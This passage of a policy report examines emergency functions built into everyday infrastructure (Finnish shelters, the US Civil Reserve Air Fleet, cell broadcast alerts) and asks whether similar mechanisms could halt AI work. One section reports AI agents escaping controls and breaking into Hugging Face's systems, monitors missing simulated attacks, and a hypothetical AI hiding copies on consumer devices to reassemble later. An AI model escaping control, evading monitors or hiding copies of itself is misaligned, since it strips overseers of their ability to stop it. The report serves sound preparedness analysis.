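# Emergency capabilities built into everyday infrastructure

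## What it means to build an emergency function into everyday infrastructure

Some infrastructure has two functions: an ordinary one, which is why people buy or tolerate it, and an emergency one, which it performs seldom or never. Finland's civil-defence shelters are an example. Finnish law requires anyone who constructs a building of at least 1,200 square metres where people will live or work to provide a shelter. The threshold is 1,500 square metres for factories, warehouses and assembly halls. The Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laeiksi pelastuslain, ajoneuvolain 30 §:n ja autoverolain 14 §:n* (2026), a draft bill to amend the Rescue Act, restates those rules and gives a 2022 total of about 50,500 shelters with 4.8 million places, in a country of some 5.5 million people. Normally, residents store belongings in the shelters under apartment blocks, and the large shelters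 cut into rock serve as car parks and sports halls. One in Helsinki has a floorball court, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported in 2023. Owners must be able to make each shelter ready for use within 72 hours.

Airliners, mobile phones, telephone exchanges and data centres all have built-in emergency functions. These functions have attracted new interest because people are asking whether anything already in place would let AI developers stop work, or coordinate with their rivals, at short notice if they had to.

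### Terms

A *latent emergency capability* is a function that lets infrastructure be used in a crisis but is seldom or never used in normal times. The *everyday function* is the ordinary service for which people buy, install or accept the infrastructure, and *activation* is switching from the everyday function to the emergency one. For a shelter in a Finnish apartment block, the everyday function is mostly storage, and activation means clearing out the storeroom and getting the shelter equipment to work.

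A *trigger holder* is the person or body with the legal authority or the technical means to activate the capability. Often, different people hold the authority and the means. The Finnish government's online guide, Suomi.fi's *Preparedness in housing companies*, explains that rescue authorities give the order to prepare shelters, but the housing company's board has to carry it out. The order does little good if nobody on the board knows how. With other infrastructure, the problem is that somebody with the technical means can act without any authority.

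The *default state* is whether the system keeps running or stops if no instruction arrives. A shelter used as a storeroom stays a storeroom until somebody orders the change. A train with a dead man's handle instead brakes automatically when the driver lets go. The choice matters most when communications fail, as they tend to in emergencies.

An emergency function can also fail through false activation or misuse. *False activation* means using it by mistake or without a real emergency. *Misuse* means that intruders use it deliberately, or that its rightful holders deliberately use it for another purpose. Shelters are nearly immune to misuse, since nobody gains much by emptying a storeroom. A function that can intercept people's calls or stop their machines is a far more attractive target.

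Latent emergency capabilities arise in different ways. Finnish builders design them into buildings from the start. Mobile network standards included a way to send one message to every handset in an area for years before most governments used it for warnings. In 2020, health authorities improvised, using the short-range radios already in people's smartphones to record who had been near whom. Improvisation is quick and uses hardware people already have, but the hardware's makers never had to decide who should control its emergency use, so someone has to decide that during the crisis.

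### Who pays, and when it is worth it

Under the shelter rule, a builder in Helsinki gets a shelter that doubles as a storeroom, but an ordinary storeroom would cost less. A simple yearly model with invented numbers shows why an owner might refuse a feature that the public would want.

Suppose a feature costs *c* a year and gives the owner an everyday benefit *b*. Each year there is a probability *p* of an emergency, in which the feature saves the public *V* if it works, and it works with reliability *r*. There is also a yearly probability *q* that someone misuses it, at a loss of *L*. The owner, who looks only at their own accounts, adopts the feature if

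*b* + *s* ≥ *c*

where *s* is any subsidy. Society gains if

*b* + *prV* − *qL* > *c*

Take *c* = 10, *b* = 8, *p* = 0.01, *V* = 1,000, *r* = 0.5, *q* = 0.02 and *L* = 50. The owner compares 8 with 10 and declines. For society the sum is 8 + 5 − 1 = 12, which is more than 10, so the refusal is a loss. A subsidy of 2 closes the gap. (It does not appear in society's sum because it only moves money from taxpayers to the owner.) Changing one number at a time gives quite different answers:

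| Case | Everyday benefit | Expected rescue value | Expected misuse loss | Total, against a cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 8 | 5 | 1 | 12 |
| Misuse costs 300 instead of 50 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Reliability of 0.2 instead of 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| No everyday use at all | 0 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

If misuse costs 300, nobody should build or subsidize the feature. With the other numbers unchanged, it breaks even when misuse costs 150. The last row shows why everyday infrastructure is worth considering. The storeroom passes the test, while a bunker that costs the same but has no other use fails by a wide margin.

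Instead of subsidizing an emergency function, a government can legally require owners to provide it at their own expense, as Finland does with shelters. The law exempts cases where a shelter would be especially expensive relative to the whole building, which in effect caps *c*.

The Finnish record is also evidence about *r*. An Interior Ministry study found the shelters in fairly good condition, partly because of their everyday use, according to the Finnish Government. That is believable, since people who visit a storeroom every week will notice a leak. But the same study concluded that knowledge and skills mattered more than the shelters' condition. Using a shelter for storage does not teach people how to operate it. Owners did not know they had to have the equipment inspected every ten years, and the inspections varied widely in quality. The study also reviewed the records of 245 inspections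 and found a small number of shelters that nobody could have made ready in 72 hours. One reason was a sewer shut-off valve that would take longer than that to repair (IEU Monitoring, 2025).

Another drawback of piggybacking is that the capability's location depends on the everyday function. The shelter duty applies to large buildings, so Helsinki has 34 percent more places than residents, while South Ostrobothnia, a region of smaller buildings, has places for only about 48 percent of its people. No one knows whether an attack would hit the areas with the most shelter places.

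The model is crude. It takes *p* as known, but nobody has measured the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe. It also treats the numbers as independent when some are linked. For example, a more sensitive trigger raises *r* because it catches more real emergencies, but it also causes more false activations, whose expected harm should be added to that of misuse.

### What an AI emergency might call for

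The most obvious need is to be able to stop a running AI model or the *compute* under it. Compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that companies use to train and run AI models. In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI escaped their intended controls and together compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes what companies have built or rebuilt since. It starts from the problem that a large AI system runs across many computers, so it can't be shut off at a single point.

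OpenAI's answer is an AI monitor that reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. The staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so the default is to stop. The company says the system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, sells a product that blocks the credentials an agent needs, either for a single request or for a whole company account.

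Such brakes are no more reliable than the monitoring that alerts someone to use them. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitors missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in every run. Anthropic designed these attacks specially for the test, so the results don't show how well the monitors perform in ordinary use.

The other need is for evidence that a rival is also holding back. Suppose two companies, or two governments, each conclude that the next generation of models is too dangerous to train. Each would hold back if it knew the other was doing so, but neither can see into the other's data centres, and an off-switch on its own machines doesn't change that. They need a way to show their own restraint and check the other's, and both must have trusted it before the crisis began. This is part of the appeal of proposals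 to build a pause function into AI chips, which both sides use. Such a scheme would itself need agreement among the countries with access to the chips, as Axios notes of one proposal.

### Circuit-breakers and escalation

Much of the writing on AI safety concerns prevention. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers what to do once AI systems are operating outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly. The right response depends on whether anything is actively resisting it.

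Some losses of control would be accidents. For example, many AI agents might interact faster than people can follow and drain a market or a power supply without any of them intending harm. For such accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends *circuit-breakers*, automatic cut-offs that engineers install in advance and can reset quickly. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, power grids disconnect equipment when the frequency drifts too far from normal, and nuclear reactors shut down when a reading leaves its safe range. All of these safeguards are based on the assumption that the problem comes from speed or from tight connections between systems, so that breaking the connection ends it.

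An AI system that deliberately works against human control would adapt, and it might wait for the reset. Gruetzemacher imagines one that has hidden pieces of itself on consumer devices, along with a small program that follows the news and reassembles the system once the authorities relax. The recommendation for such a system is *escalation*, an idea from nuclear strategy. The measures become increasingly severe, and each needs authorisation at a higher level than the last and stays in force until someone has verified that the threat is gone.

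The measures fall into three classes of severity. Class 0 measures are limited to a single facility. Class 1 covers shutting down groups of data centres, disrupting networks and disabling robots. In Class 2, governments shut down power and production widely, and the effects on medicine, food and water would probably reach billions of people. Before a move to a higher class, the damage from the incident should be about as large as the damage the measure will do.

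Gruetzemacher argues that companies and regulators could install circuit-breakers now with fairly little political difficulty, because other industries already use similar devices, whereas escalation needs legal authority at the level of national security. Gruetzemacher also argues that a breaker should disconnect the system by default if someone compromises the breaker itself.

That is sound advice for one facility, but it gets worse as the facility gets bigger, because a false activation does more harm. Gruetzemacher accepts that automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for Class 2, yet suggests in a footnote that protocols may need to default to a Class 2 shutdown without orders if nobody can reach the people in charge of the infrastructure. This looks like the riskiest idea in the paper, because an intruder who could cut officials off from their own systems could then black out a country.

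The larger difficulty is telling an accident from an adversary while it is happening. Gruetzemacher leaves detection out of the framework and concedes that the distinction needs more work. In the Hugging Face incident, the same agents fell into coordinating with one another, which sounds accidental, and broke into another company's systems, which sounds adversarial.

### Blunt instruments

Without a purpose-built capability, governments would have to improvise with whatever was available. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, an American research organisation, examines some extreme options. Its scenario is a hostile AI that has spread, or soon will, across the world's computers, and it considers only measures that the United States might take alone, at short notice and with global reach.

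One emergency capability is shutting down the internet, which could be attacked at several points. Network operators constantly announce to one another which addresses they can reach. If all the largest operators, which form the backbone, withdrew their announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of these operators are probably outside the United States, nobody publishes a full list of them, and monitoring systems would probably detect and reverse the change.

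The system that translates names into numerical addresses looks like an easier target because it rests on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of which have their headquarters in US territory. But computers all over the world keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. Software that has stored the numerical addresses does not need the names, which exist for people's convenience.

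That leaves the cables and buildings. There are more than 600 active or planned submarine cables and over 1,000 exchange points where networks meet. Disabling the 10 or 20 biggest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt a large majority of traffic, but it would not stop all of it, since satellites and private links would remain.

Every version of the shutdown has the same two defects. It would do massive harm, because people rely on the internet to run payments, public safety, traffic control and industrial plants. It would also at best contain the AI, and people would still have to remove it while coordinating without the internet.

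The other blunt option is an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear warheads detonated in space, which would burn out electronics on the ground. The strongest fields cover only about 100,000 square kilometres beneath each burst, so Vermeer estimates that the contiguous United States alone would require 50 to 100 detonations. A windowless metal-clad building weakens the field tenfold, so data centres may survive better than the power grid everyone else depends on. The detonations would also look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable at all, and notes that authorities who knew where the AI was running might prefer to cut power to a group of data centres.

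The paper sets aside such local measures because they lack global reach, so its pessimistic conclusions apply to an AI that has already spread. They do not show that a narrower capability, used earlier, would fail.

### The argument for preparing, and its critics

Vermeer concludes that planning should come before the crisis. The options in the paper are so crude partly because the scenario leaves no time to consult anyone. With agreements already in place, countries could coordinate rapid local and national responses. Gruetzemacher, who peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, takes a similar view, arguing that a serious incident would cross borders and that a government acting alone would have to violate its neighbours' sovereignty. Gruetzemacher adds that leaders are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they know that food and medicine will keep moving during it. That assurance would presumably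 also make unnecessary shutdowns more likely.

Another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025), found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. It calls for developers to prepare fast, flexible containment measures and warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. If so, a capability that takes months to assemble may be ready too late.

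Chinese authorities now treat AI partly as a matter for emergency planners. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the national emergency response plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and that later official guidelines set out four levels of severity for incidents at generative AI services. They propose acting earlier, by having developers commit in advance to safety measures that apply once a model crosses a threshold of dangerous capability. They compare this to fire-resistant building codes, as opposed to fire escapes. The comparison is fair, but an off-switch is the equivalent of a fire escape, and building codes have not made fire escapes unnecessary.

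Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, wants the means of halting AI development to exist before anyone needs them. Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, has also argued for preparing in advance. US Representative Ted Lieu co-introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require technology companies to build kill switches into their systems. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, cites the Hugging Face attack as a reason.

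The *Washington Examiner* opinion piece *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) takes the opposite view, that the switch is itself the danger. In the model's terms, it claims that *L* is enormous. The claim has some basis, because if hospitals and power companies come to depend on AI systems, whoever can stop those systems can also stop the hospitals and power companies. How much this should count against a switch depends on who holds the trigger and how hard it is to steal, which vary from design to design.

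Coordination tools look gentler because they don't turn anything off. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, favours developing them early but warns that they can also do harm. A system that lets two laboratories prove to each other that they have paused a training run could also let two companies prove that they are sticking to a price-fixing deal.

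## Commercial airliners pledged to the military: the US Civil Reserve Air Fleet

The United States gets much of its emergency airlift through contracts with airlines, rather than through a legal requirement like Finland's for shelters. Under the Civil Reserve Air Fleet (CRAF), airlines pledge aircraft and crews to the military for use in a crisis, and in exchange they can compete for the military's routine passenger and cargo business. Until they are called up, the pledged aircraft fly ordinary commercial services, carrying holidaymakers or parcels.

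The programme began by executive order in 1951, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet (CRAF)*. General Randall Reed heads US Transportation Command, which is responsible for moving American troops and supplies. He told senators in *Statement of General Randall Reed* (2026) that more than 85 percent of the country's combat power is in the continental United States, so a distant war starts with an enormous transport job. Buying enough military aircraft for that job would mean leaving many of them idle in peacetime, while the airlines already own aircraft that can cross oceans.

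### How the arrangement works

To join the fleet, an airline must hold full civil certification and have provided comparable commercial service for a year, according to *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*, a fact sheet from Air Mobility Command, which runs the Air Force's transport aircraft. Military pilots and maintenance specialists then inspect the airline's aircraft, training and crews. After it joins, the command reviews its safety record and finances every six months and sometimes puts an observer in the cockpit.

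The airline must also pledge at least 30 percent of its suitable passenger aircraft and 15 percent of its suitable cargo aircraft, according to FreightWaves' *Defense Department conscripts 6 airlines for Afghanistan evacuation* (2021). It needs four cockpit crews for each pledged aircraft, according to the 521st Air Mobility Operations Wing's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*, presumably so that the aircraft can keep flying while crews rest.

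In return, the airline gets access to government business. The military divides its peacetime charter work partly according to what each airline has pledged. Airlines can form teams, so a large passenger carrier that doesn't want to fly charters can pledge aircraft while a partner does the flying and pays it a commission. Members are also eligible to sell the government discounted tickets for officials on scheduled routes, which matters more to the large passenger carriers than charter work does. For fiscal 2007, with wars under way in Iraq and Afghanistan, the military issued contracts worth more than $2.3 billion to 11 airlines and teams, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AMC Lines Up CRAF*.

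When Air Mobility Command runs short of aircraft, it first looks for volunteers among the airlines. If they cannot fill the gap, it asks Transportation Command to activate the fleet. The commander of Transportation Command can activate any of the three stages with the approval of the Secretary of War, the administration's current name for the Secretary of Defense. Stage I is for minor regional crises and disaster relief, Stage II for a major war in one region, and Stage III for national mobilisation. The military uses only as much of each stage as it needs. After activation, airlines have 24 to 72 hours, depending on the stage, to have an aircraft and crew ready for a mission.

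An activated airliner remains a civilian aircraft. Transportation Command decides what needs to go where, but the airline's own staff fly and maintain the aircraft under civil aviation rules, and the airline can refuse a mission it considers too risky. The military therefore has the legal authority to activate the fleet but no technical means of making an airliner take off.

The government pays for the flights at rates agreed with the airlines in advance and based on the carriers' costs. Commercial insurers often exclude or cancel cover for war zones. When an airline cannot get cover on reasonable terms, the Federal Aviation Administration can insure the flight without charging a premium, and the military reimburses the agency for any claims. Without this insurance, the loss of one aircraft might cost an airline more than it had earned from the programme.

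In March 2026, Reed put the fleet at 29 carriers, the most on record, with 253 aircraft for flights between regions of the world. The aircraft count appears to leave out smaller planes for shorter routes. The last published total that includes them, from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Still Delivering … After All These Years* (2024), was about 441 aircraft.

### Three activations

The fleet existed for almost four decades before anyone activated it. The military has done so three times.

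| Crisis | Stage | Aircraft | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf War | I, then II from January 1991 | About 40 at Stage I, more at Stage II | August 1990 to May 1991 |
| Invasion of Iraq | I | 47 passenger aircraft | February to June 2003 |
| Kabul evacuation | I | 18 passenger aircraft | From 22 August 2021, for just under two weeks |

The Gulf War was by far the reserve fleet's largest test. The first call-up came on 17 August 1990, about two weeks after Iraq invaded Kuwait. The fleet supplied 62 percent of the Air Force's passenger airlift capability in the war and 27 percent of its cargo capability, according to *Military Airlift* (1996), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office. The figures are based on Air Mobility Command documents.

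The 2003 activation was narrower and covered passenger aircraft only. (The Washington Times (2021) and some other accounts date its start to February 2002, which is a year too early.)

The Kabul evacuation is the best evidence of how quickly the fleet can respond. The defence publisher Janes reported that Transportation Command began talking to the airlines on 16 August 2021, the day after the Taliban took the city. The Pentagon activated Stage I on 22 August, and the first missions flew the next day, though by then the airlines had had a week's warning. United supplied four aircraft; American, Delta, Atlas and Omni supplied three each; and Hawaiian supplied two.

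The 18 aircraft only carried evacuees onward from bases and temporary havens in other countries, which freed military aircraft for the dangerous flights out of Kabul. The Pentagon expected no major effect on commercial flights, which was reasonable because only 4 percent of the 450 enrolled aircraft were called up. According to FreightWaves, this was the first time the fleet had carried mainly civilians.

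The fleet does not appear to have been activated since, even for the American war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Reed testified 12 days into that war and mentioned activation only as a possibility. In April, DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* (2026) quoted him on the command's response, which included rerouting aircraft and moving fuel. Airlines may still have carried troops and freight for the war, since they can do so under ordinary contracts.

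Counting activations understates how much the military relies on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. Airlines in the fleet carry more than 90 percent of the military's passengers and 40 percent of its cargo day to day, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Their crews and schedulers therefore regularly practise work very close to what they would do in an emergency.

Stage III has never been tested. An airline that lends three aircraft for two weeks can cover the gaps in its schedule, but nobody knows how well the airlines, or the passengers and businesses that depend on them, would manage if the military took every pledged aircraft for months.

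### Where the incentive weakens

An airline joins if the business it expects to win, plus any other benefits, is worth at least as much as the burden of the pledge. Both the benefits and the burden can change.

The largest burden is the risk of losing customers. The government pays for the flights it orders, but a passenger or freight customer whose airline has cancelled a service will book with someone else and might not return. A carrier with many aircraft in Stage I faces this risk before its rivals do, and foreign airlines, which cannot join, do not face it at all. The August 2021 activation lasted two weeks and did little harm of this kind, but the Gulf War activation gave competitors nine months to win customers over.

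The airlines' reward is the military's routine business, which shrinks when wars end. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Tells Pentagon to Re-examine CRAF Demand Post Afghanistan* reported in 2013 that airlift demand would fall by at least 66 percent as American forces left Afghanistan. The reward is therefore smallest during a long peace, when the military needs to persuade airlines to stay, rather than during a war, when it is already using them heavily.

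The military also competes for freight with the airlines it hires. Its crews must fly a certain number of hours to stay proficient, and it makes sense to carry freight on those flights, but this means airlines aren't paid to carry that freight. GAO's *Military Airlift* (2013) found that between fiscal 2002 and 2010 the military flew more than its crews' training required, because of the wars. Pentagon guidance called for using commercial transport as much as practicable, but the Pentagon did not know whether it had done so. GAO recommended that it find out and, if possible, shift some of the work to the airlines.

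GAO's *Military Readiness* (2002) concluded that the fleet could respond as planned but that the incentives for airlines might need changing. Boeing 747s, which the military preferred for their size, had flown 94 percent of 946 commercial missions. Airlines that had pledged smaller wide-bodied aircraft, which the war plans also relied on, got little business in return.

Airlines choose aircraft for their own routes, and their choices have moved away from what the military would like. American passenger airlines retired their last 747s in 2017 in favour of smaller twin-engined aircraft that burn less fuel. The long-range part of the reserve has also shrunk, from 391 aircraft in June 2014, according to the U.S. Air Force, to 268 in August 2021, a fall of 31 percent. Reed's figure of 253 would be a further decline if it counts the same aircraft.

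Despite those numbers, the incentive may not be failing. The number of carriers rose from 24 to 29 over the same period, and the military may simply have asked for fewer aircraft. Reed told the Senate that the programme is fully subscribed and can meet wartime requirements, though a commander testifying to Congress has some reason to be upbeat. Even if the fleet is adequate now, it could become too small. Reed acknowledged that manufacturing delays are making it harder for airlines to replace old aircraft, and later in 2026 the Air Force's mobility chief warned that the shortage of new wide-bodied aircraft could make the reserve less dependable, according to Aviation Week's *USAF: Widebody Underproduction May Hamper Civil Reserve Air Fleet*.

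### Paying airlines to carry a feature they didn't want

The programme has always been weaker at moving cargo than troops. Passenger airliners carry troops well, but they lack the wide doors and strong floors that military freight needs, and even a purpose-built civilian freighter cannot take a tank.

Under the CRAF Enhancement Program in the 1980s, the Air Force tried to solve part of this problem by paying to have passenger 747s fitted with a large side cargo door and a reinforced main deck. The aircraft would carry passengers in peacetime, but in a war the airline would take out the seats and load pallets.

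A cargo door and a stronger floor add weight, which makes the aircraft burn more fuel on every flight for as long as it is in service. A passenger airline has no use for the door, so the government had to compensate it for the higher running costs as well as pay for the conversion.

The main participant was Pan American World Airways, which had around 20 of its 747s converted. Pan Am was already losing money, and it filed for bankruptcy in January 1991, just over a week before the military moved to Stage II. It stopped flying that December. The program produced a modest number of convertible aircraft, most of them at a company that lasted only a few more years. The aircraft could pass to other owners, but the Air Force had made a long-term investment in an airline that couldn't make reliable long-term commitments. Pan Am's financial weakness arguably made the offer attractive, since a healthy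 competitor had less need of a subsidy for conversions that made its aircraft heavier.

### Adoption by contract

The strength of the reserve fleet is that airlines join voluntarily and know the terms. Before signing, an airline knows which aircraft it is pledging, who can call on them, how fast it must respond and what it will earn. It can also roughly estimate the odds of being called on, since there have been three activations in the 36 years since 1990. If the terms get worse, it can pledge less or leave, and the government can tell from the enrolment figures that its offer is too low. The government would not get this information if the law required airlines to take part. Airlines must also pass a review every six months, so they are unlikely to forget what they have promised.

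A government could try similar terms with AI companies. To be eligible for public contracts, a company might have to pledge compute for emergency uses, such as testing a suspect model or finding and repairing software flaws during a wave of cyberattacks. Much like the airlines, the company would be doing its normal kind of work for a different customer at an agreed price.

A pledge to halt AI training would be harder to secure with government contracts than a pledge to provide aircraft. Airlines keep flying and earning during an activation, while a company that halts a training run leaves expensive chips idle as its rivals catch up. Airlines also fear losing customers, but the AI company's competitive risk is much more severe. Calling on all domestic competitors together would help, and the military already spreads the burden among airlines to some extent, as it did across six of them in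 2021. Foreign AI companies would not be covered, just as foreign airlines are not. The contract also gives a company a reason to comply only if the government's business is worth a lot to it. That business may not be worth enough to a developer that earns nearly all its revenue elsewhere, or expects its next model to be worth far more than any public contract.

The airlines' notice period of 24 to 72 hours is also too long for some AI emergencies. It could suit an agreed pause in training, but a response on that schedule would not come in time to stop agents that are already breaking into another company's systems. The process is slow because it involves people at every step, which also makes the fleet very hard to misuse. An intruder who forged an activation order would still have to get dispatchers and pilots at several airlines to act on it.

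## Mobile phone networks as a public warning system

A government can send a warning to millions of phones in seconds, using masts that operators built to carry calls and data. Most countries with such a system use *cell broadcast*, in which selected masts transmit one message to every compatible phone in range. The US system, Wireless Emergency Alerts, works this way.

### How one message reaches every phone

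Masts constantly transmit information that phones need to stay connected, such as the network's name, but users see hardly any of it. Cell broadcast adds readable text to this one-way traffic. *Cell Broadcast for Early Warning Systems* (Parsons and Hamilton, 2023), written for GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, describes how it works. An official writes the message and marks the target area. A computer in each operator's network, the cell broadcast centre, then works out which masts cover that area and sends them the text. In most warning systems, a gateway between the official and the centre checks the sender's identity and the message's contents, according to GSMA's *Mobile Network Public Warning Systems and the Rise of Cell-Broadcast* (2013).

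A page of text takes up 82 bytes, enough for 93 characters, and a message can run to 15 pages, or 1,395 characters. The masts repeat the message at intervals, so people who enter the area later also receive it. Each message has a serial number, which lets a phone ignore the repeats, and a code for its source and type. One range of codes is reserved for public warnings, and a phone that detects a code in that range can sound an alarm even if its owner has silenced the phone.

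The network has to deliver a text message to each phone separately. In a flooded town with 20,000 phones, that means 20,000 deliveries, all competing with people's calls to their relatives. Cell broadcast needs one transmission per mast, repeated on its own channel. It also needs no phone numbers, so foreign visitors get the warning and the authorities don't learn who was there. However, phones do not acknowledge the message, so the sender can't tell who received it.

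Anyone can fake a text message, but sending a false broadcast requires access to the warning system or a transmitter that imitates a mast. Imitating a mast is feasible. In 2019, researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder estimated that four low-power transmitters could send a fake presidential alert to about 90 percent of the phones in a 50,000-seat stadium.

### A dormant feature in the GSM standard

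Engineers developed cell broadcast in 1988 for information services, as part of GSM, the digital mobile standard that operators adopted in Europe and then in much of the world. *Technical realization of Short Message Service Cell Broadcast (SMSCB)* (1995), published by the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, compares it to teletext, the pages of news and listings that broadcasters sent alongside television pictures. Its examples are traffic reports, weather and advertising.

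Few operators found a use for cell broadcast. Some used it to transmit the position of the mast or tell customers which local calling zone they were in, according to Osmocom's *Cell Broadcast*. Wood's 2003 proposal for a public warning service, *Cell Broadcast Broker System (CBBS)*, noted that many networks had set up channels that sat idle "for lack of a suitable application".

Three years later, ETSI's *Analysis of the Short Message Service (SMS) and Cell Broadcast Service (CBS)* (2006) explained why. Operators had trouble making a business case for cell broadcast. Phone makers normally shipped handsets with it switched off, because listening for broadcasts drained the battery and talk time was a selling point. Each side's reluctance presumably reinforced the other's, since operators have little reason to send messages that most phones won't display.

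Wood expected mobile operators to worry about liability for false information and about customers leaving over trivial messages. Wood pointed out that the police don't risk losing customers this way, because people can't switch to another police force.

In terms of the model at the start of the report, the everyday benefit *b* of cell broadcast was close to zero. The cost *c* was also low because the masts already existed, but even a low cost was too much for a feature that earned nothing. ETSI suggested that operators might need legislation or money before they would support emergency messages. Cell broadcast had first been used for warnings in 2005, 17 years after engineers developed it.

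Cell broadcast's commercial failure turned out to be useful for public warning. Parsons and Hamilton now advise against using it commercially, because people who tire of the messages can switch them off. Everyday use helps Finnish shelters and the reserve air fleet, but people would learn to ignore a warning channel filled with advertisements.

### How governments brought operators in

The United States relied on persuading mobile operators to carry alerts. The Warning, Alert and Response Network (WARN) Act of October 2006 let each operator decide whether to take part. The U.S. Code's *Federal Communications Commission duties* sets out the terms. An operator that declines must tell its existing customers and anyone buying a phone. An operator that joins may not charge extra for alerts, but if it follows the rules, customers cannot sue it over harm from an alert it sent or failed to send.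 RCR Wireless reported that the industry had asked for voluntary participation and liability protection.

Many operators signed up, which GSMA credits to the law and the framework set by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator. The liability clause directly addressed the fear Wood had described, at no cost to the taxpayer. The FCC adopted technical rules in 2008, but the service did not start until 2012.

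A 2018 European Union directive required mobile operators to transmit public warnings from 21 June 2022 in any member country that had a public warning system. Governments could choose cell broadcast or another method that was as effective. Latvia's State Fire and Rescue Service, for example, compared cell broadcast with text messages to phones in a given area and with an app.

Who pays also varies:

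| Country | Why operators take part | Who pays | Service since |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary, with liability protection | Operators, who can't add a charge | 2012 |
| Chile | Legal duty to carry alerts free | Government for the sending system, operators for their networks | 2011 |
| Germany | Legal duty | Government for operators' set-up costs, operators for maintenance | 2023 |

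Argentina plans to cover set-up costs from its universal service fund, while operators pay the running costs, according to GSMA's *Unlocking Universal Service Funds for early warning systems*.

A mobile phone warning system costs little for national infrastructure. Parsons and Hamilton estimate an initial $1.2 million to $2.5 million for a country with three operators. New Zealand, which has three, paid more. According to its supplier, the system cost €6.8 million to set up, or a little over €1 per resident, with a budget of about €1.9 million a year. Samoa's estimate in 2012 was $330,000, including five years of maintenance. The cost isn't necessarily low for a small country, because it needs the same core equipment as a larger one.

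### Germany, and the limits of the technology

Before 2021, the German government relied on warning channels other than cell broadcast, including apps that people had to download. Local authorities had taken down many of their sirens after the Cold War. After floods killed more than 180 people in western Germany in July 2021, most of them in the Ahr valley, the government decided to introduce cell broadcast. The first nationwide test took place on 8 December 2022, and the service opened in February 2023.

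Germany is the clearest case of missing technology, but in the Ahr valley the evacuation order also came late. The district authorities did not order people near the river to leave until shortly after 11 p.m., when the flood had already swept through villages upstream. Cell broadcast would have carried that order to many more phones, but it would not have made the authorities issue it earlier.

Countries that have cell broadcast still have gaps in coverage. Australia tested its new system, AusAlert, on 27 July 2026, ahead of a launch planned for October. Xinhua's *Australian gov't hails successful test of national emergency warning system* (2026) reports that 94 percent of the targeted masts sent the signal, against a benchmark of 90 percent. The share of masts can't be used to tell whether the system meets the target ETSI set in 2006, which was to reach 97 percent of people in the affected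 area within five minutes.

Some Australians missed the test even though they could make calls. *Australia warning test shows Cell Broadcast blind spot* (Mitchell, 2026) explains that a phone can call and text over Wi-Fi but can receive a broadcast only from a mast. This matters most in remote areas, where people depend on Wi-Fi because the mobile signal is poor. A technology reviewer who lined up 28 devices found that 19 stayed silent, according to 4BC's *Missed today's emergency test?* (2026). This suggests that the official figure is a poor guide to how many people got the message, although one person's devices aren't a representative sample of the nation's phones.

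### Hawaii: 38 minutes to correct a mistake

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii showed a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. It told people to seek shelter immediately and added that this was not a drill.

Hawaii's emergency management agency was running an exercise when an employee missed or misunderstood the instructions that it was a test, believed the threat was real, and sent a false missile alert. A mix-up between two shift supervisors had left the exercise without enough supervision, and the agency did not require a second officer to confirm a missile alert. The Honolulu *Star-Advertiser* lists these causes in *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*. The equipment worked properly, and nobody had hacked it.

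The agency found out almost at once:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The false alert goes out |
| 8:09 | The agency tells the governor it is false |
| 8:12 | Staff cancel the alert, which stops the repeats |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a denial on social media |
| 8:24 | The governor shares the denial |
| 8:45 | A correction reaches phones |

MPR News (2018) reported that the governor blamed part of the delay on not knowing his Twitter password. Meanwhile, many people who called 911 could not get through, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*.

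The cancellation at 8:12 did little good because the cancel command in the 1995 cell broadcast standard only stops masts from repeating a message. Phones that have already received the message keep it, and their owners are not told of the cancellation. The agency had to send a second alert to tell people that the first was false. It had a ready-made text for a missile attack but none for a false alarm, so staff had to work out how to send a correction and then write it. The FCC concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the delay in correcting it.

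### Valencia and Texas: warnings that came too late

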